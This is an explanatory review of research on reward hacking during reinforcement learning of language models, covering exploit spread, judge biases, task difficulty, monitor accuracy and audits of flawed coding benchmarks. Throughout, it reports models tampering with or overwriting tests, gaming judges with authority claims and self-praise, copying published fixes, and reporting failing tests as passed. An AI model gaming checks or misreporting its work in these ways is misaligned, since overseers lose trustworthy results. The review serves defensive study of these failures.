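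Lyu and colleagues deliberately chose clear cases. They trained a policy only if its highest exposure was at least 2.5 and at least 1.3 times the next highest, and they dropped another planned pair because the two measures didn't disagree reliably enough. These criteria and the near tie in the failed prediction suggest that exposure is a reliable predictor when one exploit's exposure is well above the others', but much less reliable when several are close.

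### Later takeovers

Use of a second exploit later rose sharply in six of the 46 main and follow-up runs. In each case, the judge accepted the second exploit more often than the first, as the growth condition requires.

The second run in the table shows how far this can depart from the exposure ranking. The missing proof started with an exposure of 0.89, less than half the lowest starting exposure of any exploit that took off in the main runs. Its onset came 20 steps after the authority claim's, but it had taken over by step 300.

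At the start, the judge accepted about 21 per cent of all responses but 61 per cent of those using the authority claim, which put that exploit far above average. Once the authority claim filled most of each group, only the missing proof, accepted 90 per cent of the time, was still well above average. Honest attempts at the hard problems, which had succeeded about one time in six, were now far below average, so training made them even rarer.

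A takeover also requires that the policy still produces the exploit with the higher acceptance rate. In the first run in the table, which had the same judge and the same pair of exploits, the policy had stopped using the missing-proof exploit by then, and the authority claim kept its lead. In the last two runs, the first exploit already had the higher acceptance rate, and no takeover followed. To predict which exploit will dominate at the end of training, a developer needs the acceptance rates of the exploits that the policy still produces after the first takeover, and exposure measured at the start doesn't show which ones those will be.

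### Biases added to a judge on purpose

The exploits described so far replace the answer with something empty, but when a judge grades open-ended writing, an exploit can be a habit added to a real answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied such habits by adding known biases to a judge that scores responses against a list of criteria.

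They gave each response a clean score and added a bonus of 0.5 if a second judge found a chosen feature, which was either particular words, a warm or blessing tone, praise of the response itself, or a fixed three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, rewarding one feature per run. Unlike Lyu and colleagues, they define onset as the point when the feature is common in high-scoring responses and the rewarded score has diverged from the clean one.

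Wang and colleagues measured how closely a feature is tied to the task by comparing, over the first 60 steps, the odds that a good response contains it with the odds that a poor one does. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good responses than in poor ones.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
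| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Format | – | never exploited |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | – | never exploited |

Within each dataset, the features less closely tied to good work took longer to spread. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature that accompanies good responses, making it more common before the policy has learned to seek the bonus, whereas it discourages a feature that accompanies poor ones. Self-praise was slow to appear but lowered the final HealthBench score the most, to 36.1, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for a model trained without any bias.

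Wang and colleagues attribute the policy's failure to exploit two of the biases to rarity, since warm closing wishes are unusual in instruction-following tasks and rigid formats are unusual in medical answers. Rarity corresponds to low propensity in Lyu and colleagues' score. The second judge is meant to give the bonus whenever the feature appears, so differences in acceptance rate can explain little of the variation in onset. Differences in propensity, including those that arise during early training, would have to explain most of it. The odds ratio may be one reason that propensity rises faster for some features than for others, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from the effect of how common each feature was at the start.

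The odds ratios come from six runs and are imprecise. For the format bias on VerInstruct, the ratio was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60, a larger difference than that between the two fastest biases on HealthBench. The difference between self-praise and the other features is too large for this noise to explain, but the order of the others is uncertain.

On HealthBench, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 also made the bias towards particular words begin earlier, at step 70 instead of step 133. The larger bonus had almost no effect on how quickly the format bias spread once it had begun. Wang and colleagues link the format bias's slow spread to the difficulty of the format, which the untrained policy produced in only 66 per cent of attempts when directly asked, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other three features.

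### Exploits too rare to count

Lyu and colleagues' evidence comes from a single 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers. The 12 main runs in which use of an exploit grew rapidly share only three starting policies. The detectors cover only the 14 known exploit families, so a stronger policy could discover an exploit with no score.

In the main runs, planted examples also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. Without these examples, every exploit would have had an exposure below 0.03, even if the judge had accepted all the exploits.

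Natural propensities have been high enough in other settings, including the run by Huang and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues describe another run, in which a policy with no planted exploits collapsed into stock openers of fewer than 30 tokens. Their judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted such openers on about 70 per cent of a set of general questions. With that acceptance rate and 256 rollouts per step, an exploit needs a propensity of only 1.1 per cent to reach an exposure of 1.92. Neither run tests whether exposure would have predicted the right exploit.

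The propensity for rarer exploits is difficult to measure at all. If an exploit never appears in 4,000 samples, its rate could still be as high as 0.075 per cent. EleutherAI tried to measure lower rates with the importance sampling described earlier. It fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning, had the copy write out its reasoning on coding problems, and used the opening words of that reasoning to start the original model's reasoning.

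The absolute estimates were poor. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 100,000 times lower than the true exploit rate of about 3 in 10,000. The trend was more useful. The slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the six cases in which an exploit type later exceeded a 10 per cent rate from the ten in which it didn't. EleutherAI considers this test too easy, because it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. The models were also trained by fine-tuning on examples rather than by reinforcement learning.

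The estimates were too low because the borrowed openings made the model reason about exploiting the checker from the start, but most of its early exploits didn't begin with such reasoning. At one early checkpoint, 62.5 per cent of the successful exploits followed reasoning that didn't mention exploiting, cheating or bypassing anything. In those cases, the model had set out to solve the problem and had written code that happened to pass the flawed checker.

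## How the difficulty of the real task tilts the race

Exposure measures how often an exploit earns reward, but the exploit also has to compete with honest attempts at the task. Honest attempts compete less well when the task is hard, and in the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, exploits spread only on hard problems. Harder tasks make honest reward rarer, give each accepted rollout a larger advantage, and require longer honest solutions.

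### Why harder tasks favour exploits

Under the growth condition, an exploit can spread at a lower acceptance rate on a harder task, because honest attempts succeed less often. Difficulty also affects what the policy learns from each GRPO group, as the table shows for groups of 16 rollouts. The middle column gives the chance that 16 honest attempts earn differing rewards. If they all earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them. The last column gives the advantage of one accepted exploit in a group with 15 honest attempts, assuming those attempts succeed at exactly the average rate.

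| Honest success rate | Honest groups with something to learn from | Advantage of one accepted exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.75 |
| 2% | 28% | 3.26 |
| 20% | 97% | 1.68 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 0.91 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.31 |
| 99% | 15% | 0.09 |

Training favours exploits most on problems that the policy never solves. The policy learns nothing from honest attempts at them, and a single accepted exploit gets the largest advantage the formula allows. At a success rate of 50 per cent, almost every group contains honest attempts that the policy can learn from, and an exploit gets about a quarter as much advantage.

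The length of the intended solution has a less direct effect, because a pure outcome reward doesn't penalise extra steps. But each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If each step goes right 95 per cent of the time, a five-step solution succeeds 77 per cent of the time and a 20-step solution 36 per cent, while a two-step exploit succeeds 90 per cent of the time on either task. Long solutions are also more likely to hit a length limit and receive no reward, and some developers penalise length itself.

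The difficulty of the exploit also affects how quickly a model learns it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems that included a hint the model could exploit. When the hint was direct, reward came close to its maximum within a few training steps. Reward rose more slowly with each further hop needed to use the hint, from one to three, but still ended near the maximum in all four versions.

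A harder task may not favour the exploit at all if the exploit becomes harder too. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that this is why their models exploited tests less often on LeetCode than on the easier HumanEval exercises. But an exploit that replaces the whole evaluation works equally well on every task, however hard.

### Changing the difficulty of the training set

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, varied difficulty in a setting where exploits arose without planted examples. They trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems for 400 steps, with 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. The model wrote its programs without reasoning first. A program could overwrite the function that ran its tests. The problem description named that function but didn't suggest tampering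 with it.

The experiment used three training sets of 992 problems each. The starting model solved the problem in 20 per cent of attempts on the hard set, 38 per cent on the medium set and 49 per cent on the easy set. Each set was used for ten training runs, with the data in a different order each time. A run counted as exploitative if exploits came to outnumber correct responses or if correct responses nearly disappeared.

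Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard set ended in exploitation, compared with six of ten on the easy set. Exploitation also began about 70 steps later on the easy set. The difference in counts is not conclusive by itself (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.09), but the delay was highly significant, and runs with monitors showed the same trend.

The hard set left out every problem that the starting model solved in all 16 attempts, while the easy set took the easiest problems available. The published averages are consistent with the easy set having swapped nearly 300 problems that the model almost never solved for the same number that it always solved. That swap would move about 29 per cent of the training set from the top row of the table above to below the bottom row, where an exploit gains nothing over an honest attempt. So the result may be due as much to removing problems the model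 almost never solved as to adding problems where honest attempts reliably earn reward.

Another of their experiments supports the explanation based on advantages. They replaced the all-or-nothing reward with partial credit for each test passed, which raised the average reward in a group. The first 50 exploits then received smaller advantages, and the gap between the first exploit and the takeover grew. But the overall delay was not statistically significant, and exploitation ended up about as common as with the all-or-nothing reward.

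Training can also reinforce an exploit when it accompanies a correct solution. In one test, Wong and colleagues used the true labels to exclude every rollout that had overwritten the tests without solving the problem. Exploits still took over in four of ten runs. Some of the remaining rollouts had both solved the problem and overwritten the tests, and rewarding them reinforced the overwriting.

Easier data gave mixed results in two other environments, where Wong and colleagues combined it with improved monitors. In a medical chat task, the exploit was to agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, and easier questions helped reduce it. In a biography task, the exploit was to invent facts to score higher for detail, and easier subjects slightly weakened the protection from one type of monitor.

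### Difficulty and the accuracy a monitor needs

According to the earlier penalty formula, a monitor must catch a larger share of exploits on harder tasks, but that formula left out false alarms. Wong and colleagues included them by simulating monitors that missed exploits and raised false alarms at random, so the policy had no pattern to learn. In the coding task, a program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing its tests, and a flagged response lost 3.

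With a monitor that is right 90 per cent of the time, a successful exploit earns an average reward of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. When exploits began to take over, honest attempts at the intended solution succeeded about 35 per cent of the time. Their average reward was higher, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 less 0.3 for false alarms, or 1.25.

The same arithmetic gives a general rule for this reward scheme. If the monitor is correct with probability m and honest attempts succeed at rate s, honesty pays better when

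s > 2(1 − m)

A monitor with 90 per cent accuracy is enough once honest attempts succeed more than 20 per cent of the time. On the hard set, honest attempts start at a 20 per cent success rate, so such a monitor would only break even. With 70 per cent accuracy, honest attempts have to succeed more than 60 per cent of the time, and with 50 per cent accuracy no success rate is high enough. On the easy set, where honest attempts start at a 49 per cent success rate, a monitor with about 76 per cent accuracy would be enough.

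Real monitors mostly did worse than simulated ones of similar accuracy, because their errors followed patterns that the policy could learn to exploit. The rule therefore gives the accuracy a monitor must keep throughout training, during which its accuracy may fall well below where it started.

### Difficulty changes behaviour without any training

The experiments described so far train the model. Other studies do no further training and measure how often a model uses an exploit on easy and hard versions of a task. These studies show how difficulty affects the model's tendency to exploit, but they can't show which behaviour training would reinforce.

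Roth, Samanta and colleagues (*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, 2026) planted exploits in text games so that a program could detect their use with certainty. In each game's simulated file system, a hidden file contained the solution, and the source code had a bug that allowed illegal moves. The researchers ran five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at five levels of difficulty.

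| Game | What changes | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Guesses allowed | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks to move | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 15-Puzzle | Random moves in the initial shuffle | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 50 |

In most combinations of model and game, the share of games with an exploit rose at every level. Each combination had only ten games per level, so one more game with an exploit raises the rate by ten percentage points. The upward trend is therefore more reliable than the size of any single increase. Opening a file also counted as an exploit, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might do this out of curiosity.

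They also kept the game fixed and made the solution file harder to find. Exploitation fell as they buried the file deeper and finally encrypted it. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file every time when the prompt gave its location and never when they had to look for it. As in the training result with the hints, exploitation depended on how hard the exploit was compared with the task.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* kept the available exploits the same but made the tasks harder to do honestly, by adding steps and uncertainty or by tightening the budget. None of its 13 models exploited the harder versions less often. Some increases were too small to be significant by themselves, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise from 0 to 1.8 per cent, so the evidence is the consistency across models.

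### Tasks with no honest solution

The most difficult tasks are those that can't be solved honestly. ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini introduced in 2025, alters the tests of coding problems so that no correct program can pass them. Any program that passes must be an exploit, and the right response is to report that the task can't be done.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran three open models on tasks with an honest success rate of zero. On one with contradictory tests, Qwen3.6-27B tampered with the tests or otherwise cheated in 97 per cent of runs, although the instructions told it not to modify them. On another, it cheated in 41 per cent of runs. Since neither task could be solved honestly, difficulty can't be the only influence on how often a model cheats.

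They then looked for an internal signal that might precede the cheating. They had each model write short stories, none involving cheating, in which everyday tasks such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data were going either well or badly. They subtracted the model's average internal activations for the stories going well from those for the stories going badly, and called the resulting direction "task badness". The signal rose as they told the model about more failed attempts, up to about ten, but hardly changed when they increased a different number in the same sentence.

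In Qwen's runs on the impossible tasks, the signal rose from 3.8 to 6.1 per cent of the overall size of the activations during the ten turns before the first tampering. It rose by only 0.2 points over the matching turns of honest runs. After the tampering it fell to 0.8 per cent, close to its level on solvable tasks. No single level predicted cheating, because 73 per cent of the honest runs also reached the level at which the others had cheated. The rise within a run was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.77.

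To test whether the signal contributes to cheating, the researchers added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations as it worked. Subtracting a moderate amount lowered the cheating rate on the first task from 97 to 39 per cent, and the model kept trying honest fixes for longer. Adding the same amount raised the rate on the second task from 41 to 87 per cent. Subtracting twice as much eliminated cheating, but the model then reported failing tests as passed, so the lack of cheating in that case does not show that it was working honestly.

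These interventions were about ten times larger than the natural rise, and that rise probably accounts for only part of ordinary cheating. The pattern also varied by model. Gemma-4-31B showed a smaller rise on the impossible tasks. The researchers also tested GPT-OSS-20B on difficult but solvable problems, and its signal was high in failing runs whether or not it cheated. Each model faced only one or two tasks in this analysis.

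If repeated failure also makes exploits more likely during training, hard problems raise both an exploit's propensity and its advantage. A propensity measured on easy prompts, or in single attempts without feedback, might then be too low for the prompts where exploits earn the most reward. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that rewarding exploits on hard problems could strengthen the link between failure and cheating, but they did no training to test this.

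### Does easier data prevent exploits or postpone them?

Wong and colleagues continued those ten runs from 400 to 800 steps to test whether the easy set had only delayed exploitation. Rates of exploitation and performance on the test problems barely changed. Most runs that had gone 400 steps without exploitation went another 400 without it, which is evidence against a mere delay.

Two things weaken this evidence. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which normally falls to near zero by the end of a run. If the extension kept that schedule, updates after step 400 may have been too small to start a takeover. The runs also used the same easy problems throughout, so they don't show what would happen if harder ones were added later.

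If only the growth condition mattered, easier data would only postpone the exploit. A program that successfully replaces its tests always passes, while honest attempts at these problems still fail fairly often, so the exploit should spread in every run that keeps producing it. This doesn't explain the four honest runs. Rewarding honest programs may have made overwriting so rare that the policy stopped sampling it. Training similarly made an always-accepted phrase less common in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues. If that is what happened in the four runs, easier data can protect a policy permanently, but only if the exploit is rare enough when training begins.

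A curriculum, which starts with easy problems and moves on to harder ones, might keep this protection without giving up the hard problems. Wong and colleagues recommend it as an alternative to easier data, though they compared fixed datasets and never changed the difficulty during a run. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) offers some theoretical support by analysing a simple agent that learns to intercept a target. When reward was frequent, a curriculum made little difference. When it was rare, the agent sometimes couldn't learn without one, especially if it also had an incentive to save effort. In that case, the curriculum helped it avoid poor strategies that were easy to settle on. However, the model has no faulty checker, and an exploit that earns as much reward as the intended solution remains attractive even if the agent trained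 on easier problems first.

The more direct evidence goes against the usual easy-to-hard ordering. Across 325 training runs on LeetCode problems, Deng and colleagues found that this ordering made exploitation worse. One possible reason is that it groups the hard problems together, so the policy goes through many consecutive updates in which exploits have large advantages and honest successes are scarce. A mixed order would spread those updates out.

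The order of problems can still help if the developer chooses it with exploits in mind. Deng and colleagues used their statistical model of training to screen possible curricula, then tested their choices in real runs. With the same problems in the selected orders, exploits still became dominant, but training ran 96.6 per cent longer before they did, and performance on the task improved.

The experiment by Wong and colleagues can't measure what a model loses by avoiding hard problems altogether. Models trained on the easy set scored about four percentage points higher on the same test problems than models trained on the hard set, but many of the hard-set runs had spent much of their training on exploits. A fair estimate of the loss would compare the two sets using a checker that no model could exploit.

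The earlier table suggests that dropping problems the policy never solves loses little at first, because honest attempts at them give it nothing to learn from. Dropping problems it solves 2 to 20 per cent of the time would lose more, since each honest success on them receives a large advantage and may teach a skill that easier problems don't require. Problems move between these groups as the policy improves, so a developer who removes the unsolved ones at the start has to test them again later.

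Securing the checker on a hard problem removes the exploit's reward while keeping the problem in training. A developer who can't secure every checker would have reason to start with the problems the policy seldom solves, because one accepted exploit has the greatest effect there.

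## How common exploitable flaws are in training environments

A training environment combines a task, the files and tools the policy can use, and the checker that grades the result. Published estimates of the share of environments with a flaw that a policy could exploit range from under 2 per cent to more than half. Environments do differ, but much of that range arises because researchers count different things.

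### Three ways to count

Most researchers measure how common exploitable flaws are by counting the tasks on which a search finds an exploit. Others look at what models submit and count how often the checker rewarded wrong work. Counting every task for which an exploit exists is of little use for understanding training. If the checker runs a fixed set of tests, nearly every task would be counted, because a program that stores the expected output for each tested input will pass.

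How many exploitable flaws a search finds depends heavily on who or what does the searching. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for exploits in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that draws on real open-source projects. In each task, a coding agent receives an issue (a bug report or feature request) and edits the project's code to resolve it. The edit, called a patch, is checked against tests that accompanied the developers' own fix. Rajan gave a language model the issue, the tests and part of the developers' fix, and told it to write patches that passed without resolving the issue. A passing patch counted as an exploit only if it behaved differently from the developers' fix on further inputs.

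| Attacker | Tasks with an exploit | Tasks where the difference appears on an input stated in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the developers' fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages of three runs. With the fix shown, the model exploited 35 of the 49 tasks (71 per cent) in at least one of the three runs. The last column is stricter because a patch that differs only on other inputs may be a valid alternative.

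Gupta and Joshi quote an earlier version of this audit, which gave 28.5 per cent for SWE-bench Verified and at least 25 per cent for R2E-Gym, a collection of similar environments for training. Rajan lowered the first figure after finding that three of the 14 tasks counted as exploitable had passed only with the developers' own fix. The revised count for R2E-Gym is two to four exploitable tasks out of 16. With so few tasks, the true rate could be from about 4 to 50 per cent.

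A policy in training gets many more attempts than these attackers did, though nobody instructs it to look for exploits. In the LeetCode runs by Wong and colleagues, the policy answered each problem about 100 times, so it could produce exploits that an attacker limited to a few attempts would probably miss.

Counting responses instead of tasks changes the rate again. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents*, used a nine-billion-parameter model to generate eight patches per task for tasks from SWE-Gym, another training collection. They found that 26 per cent of the distinct passing patches were wrong, and that 52 per cent of the tasks with any passing patch had at least one that was wrong.

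Audits of a single benchmark can also disagree. Rajan found exploits on nine of 112 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, but confirmed only 12 (0.9 per cent) of 1,344 passing patches from leading models as wrong. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5 per cent of passing attempts on DeepSWE. The two audits used different models, attempts, and standards of proof. Rajan required a difference on a stated requirement and the agreement of three model reviews. A prevalence figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the attacker, the number of attempts, and the rule for deciding that a response is wrong.

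### Short programs and extended tests

The usual audit of short programming exercises runs existing answers against a larger set of tests. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowers models' measured success by as much as 19.3 to 28.9 per cent. On MBPP, a similar set of Python exercises, the original tests accept 15.3 per cent of the untrained model's answers that an extended set rejects.

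Extended tests can be wrong too. MBPP has about three tests per exercise and the extended set about 105, but for most exercises the two sets have no tests in common, and users have reported faulty tests in the extended set. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes a training experiment in which 2,821 responses were rewarded for passing the original tests but failed the extended ones. A check of all 2,821 found real bugs in about 48 per cent. In two other model families, the shares were 45 and 63 per cent. So if a developer counts every response that passes only the original tests as a false positive, the calculated false-positive rate may be about twice the true one.

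The same work tested an audit that takes little compute and runs before training. It draws 16 answers per exercise from the untrained model and counts those that pass the original tests but fail the extended ones. The counts correlated closely with where undeserved reward later appeared (rank correlation 0.80). The audit works well because it comes close to measuring exposure, but it can't detect an exploit that the untrained model almost never tries.

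### Fuzzing a checker

Fuzzing is a standard way to test software by feeding it many awkward inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) used it to test checkers before any training. Ray wrote three faulty checkers with common programming mistakes and a strict version of each, then generated responses designed to trigger the mistakes. Any response that a faulty checker accepted but its strict version rejected pointed to a specific bug.

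| Checker | Planted bugs | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical answers | Accepts the right number anywhere in the response, ignores contradictory answers, allows too much numerical error | 83.2% |
| Tool calls (structured requests to other software) | Checks that required fields exist but not what they contain, ignores extra or duplicate fields | 86.9% |
| Short programs | Runs only the visible tests, accepts printed text as a result, has no time limit | 55.7% |

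These rates show how easily a simple search finds such bugs, but not how common the bugs are in practice, because Ray planted them and chose the inputs. Drawing from a fixed pool of response templates, the search found an exploit in the mathematics checker within two tries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four tries in all 100. A minimal reinforcement learner choosing among mathematics templates reached an average reward of 0.97, while the strict checker accepted only 17 per cent of its responses. When the strict checker supplied the reward, the learner reached 0.91, and every rewarded response was correct by the strict standard. A language model chooses from a much larger set of responses, so its search would take longer.

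Ray also fuzzed existing open-source checkers. One widely used mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which contained the right number in running text but did not mark it as the final answer. Whether accepting them was an error depends on the format the designer requires. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76 per cent of all responses, compared with 90 per cent for the first. A third tool, for structured data, also accepted no wrong responses, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A low false-positive rate is reassuring only if the checker can also parse and accept correct work.

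### Mathematics and formal proof

Rules that match a final answer to a key seldom accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99 per cent of the mathematical answers such rules accept are correct. But the rules accept only 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers on average, and 35 to 58 per cent on general science questions. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5 per cent were correct, and the most common reasons for rejection were differences in language, formatting or notation.

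A checker's settings can matter as much as the software. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the same set of rewritten correct answers. The same audit also found a repeatable false positive, in which one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more. A policy could exploit this only if it could already get very close to the right answer.

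A checker is easier to exploit when it tests a stand-in for the goal. On one logic benchmark, the task was to find a general rule that explained a set of examples, but the checker tested only whether the response gave each example the right label. Gupta and Joshi report that trained models often listed the labels instead of finding a rule, and that one model did so on up to 74 per cent of hard tasks.

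Software such as Lean checks every step of a formal mathematical proof, but the formal statement being proved may not express the intended problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five benchmarks of formal proofs and reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven, according to Gupta and Joshi. Some of these defects, such as trivially true statements and loopholes in the grading software around Lean, inflate scores. Others lower scores by making a problem impossible to prove. The total includes both kinds, so it doesn't give the share of problems that a policy could exploit.

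### Agentic tasks

An agentic task requires many steps and usually gives the model control of a computer, so the model has more ways to affect its own grade. Rajan used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack four recent benchmarks, generally once without access to the tests and once with access. Terminal-Bench tasks require the agent to work by typing commands, and Terminal-Bench-Science grades scientific results.

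| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Tasks exploited |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 (23%) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 (8.0%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 (3.2%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 (1.5%) |

These are minimum figures for one attacker. On SWE-bench Pro V2, another 35 tasks had passing patches that Rajan could neither confirm nor rule out as exploits. On the two terminal benchmarks, only an attacker that had read the tests succeeded, and a policy in training normally can't read them.

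Longer attacks on the scientific tasks also failed. An agent given an hour per task and told to try several approaches exploited none of 61. Rajan then corrupted the reference solutions' outputs in known ways and submitted them to the graders. Five of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong results, including one that accepted a table with most of its data missing. The earlier attacks had missed all five flaws, so a failed attack doesn't prove that a grader is sound.

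Earlier terminal tasks were easier to exploit. Rajan cites an audit in which Zhong and colleagues (2026) found exploits on 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16 per cent. They relied on a language model to confirm the exploits and manually checked 49 environments. Another audit, BenchJack, reported 219 flaws in 10 agent benchmarks, but the share of tasks affected can't be worked out from that count.

Models also differ in how often they use exploits on identical tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Gupta and Joshi report exploit rates from 0 to 22.3 per cent across thirteen frontier models. An environment's exploit rate can therefore only be stated for a given model.

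Developers have fine-tuned coding models on collections of agents' attempts, keeping those whose patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches from one collection alongside the correct fixes and found that 6.9 per cent were wrong. The rate was 5.4 per cent in a collection from R2E-Gym and 2.3 per cent in one from Nvidia. Language models made all the final judgements, and three reviews of the first collection gave rates between 6.4 and 10.5 per cent. Training on such collections teaches a model to produce some exploits before reinforcement learning begins, as happened in Countdown-Code.

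### How tests that reject correct work help exploits

A checker can also favour an exploit by rejecting honest work. If honest attempts are correct at rate s and the checker rejects a share n of the correct ones, they earn the reward at rate s(1 − n). The growth condition becomes

a > s(1 − n)

Suppose 60 per cent of honest attempts are correct and the tests reject half of those. Honest attempts then earn the reward 30 per cent of the time, so an exploit that is accepted 40 per cent of the time becomes more common during training. With accurate tests, the same exploit would disappear. An exploit that tampers with the evaluation gains the most because it avoids the faulty tests altogether.

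In 2026, OpenAI examined 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified and, as Rajan reports, found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. These 82 or so tasks make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500, although The Decoder applied the 59.4 per cent figure to the whole benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The company withdrew that recommendation a few months later, after auditing SWE-bench Pro and estimating that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

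For the second audit, OpenAI used AI agents that could inspect the code and run the tests, and five software engineers then independently reviewed each flagged task, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. The engineers found tests with too little coverage in 9.4 per cent of tasks, while the agents found them in 4.1 per cent. An audit by agents alone may therefore underestimate this defect, the one that most directly allows wrong patches to pass. A separate audit, in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable, some because the tests required names that were not in the issue.

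Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 public tasks and repaired or removed 480 of them.

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Fault in the grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Instructions give away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 |
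| Tests cover too little | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The defects in the first three rows, which make correct solutions fail, account for 84 per cent of the 480 tasks. Leaked solutions and weak tests account for 12 per cent. The total is higher than OpenAI's estimate partly because it includes every task with a task-specific edit. In 223 cases the edit changed only the grading files, for example to run fewer irrelevant tests.

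Training collections also contain tests that reject valid fixes. Zhang and colleagues asked two models from different developers to examine every test requirement in 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks. When either model suspected that a requirement was unfair, both wrote alternative fixes and ran the tests on them. In 55 per cent of tasks, the tests rejected at least one fix that was consistent with the issue description.

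In one such task, the issue asked for a warning about an outdated feature but didn't specify its wording, while the test required the developers' exact sentence. In one GRPO group of eight, every patch added a warning, but only two used that sentence and passed. Four others failed only that test. By the formula for a group with two accepted rollouts, the two that passed each get an advantage of +1.62, and the four each get −0.54 although they did what the issue asked.

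Such errors were most common on the tasks the model solved least often. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74 per cent of those the model never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20 per cent of those it sometimes solved. Over-strict tests are therefore most common on tasks where an accepted exploit would increase reward the most. A low success rate may also reflect bad tests rather than a hard problem, which makes it harder to sort training data by difficulty.

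### Where flaws come from

Many of these errors arise because the tests were written for a different purpose. Developers write tests to protect their own fix from later changes, so the tests may reasonably check its exact wording or internal structure. Such tests become unfair when they are used to grade solutions written from a description that omits those details. About half of the errors Zhang and colleagues found involved behaviour that the issue didn't request. Before adding a task, the people who assemble these collections typically check only that the original code fails the tests and the developers' fix passes. That check can't show whether a different correct fix would fail or a wrong one would pass.

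Language models often write over-strict tests as well. When Rajan used one to write tests that would block known exploits, 61.9 per cent of the usable results rejected the developers' own fix. Models that judge answers directly more often make the opposite mistake and accept wrong work.

Flaws also arise when the agent can change software that the grader relies on. SWE-bench Pro originally graded each patch in the same environment the agent had used. The grader restored the test files, but not the other software it needed. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could earn full marks by altering that software without touching the project's code. In ordinary runs, some agents that couldn't download a required component made a fake one outside their patch. Their patches passed in the agent's environment but failed when Dan and colleagues applied them to a clean copy of it.

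The third source is access to the answer. With network access, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 downloaded the project they were working on. In an earlier test, another frontier model copied published fixes on 351 tasks that it solved, and it solved only 237 of those tasks once Dan and colleagues blocked the site hosting the fixes. The answer can also be inside the environment. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

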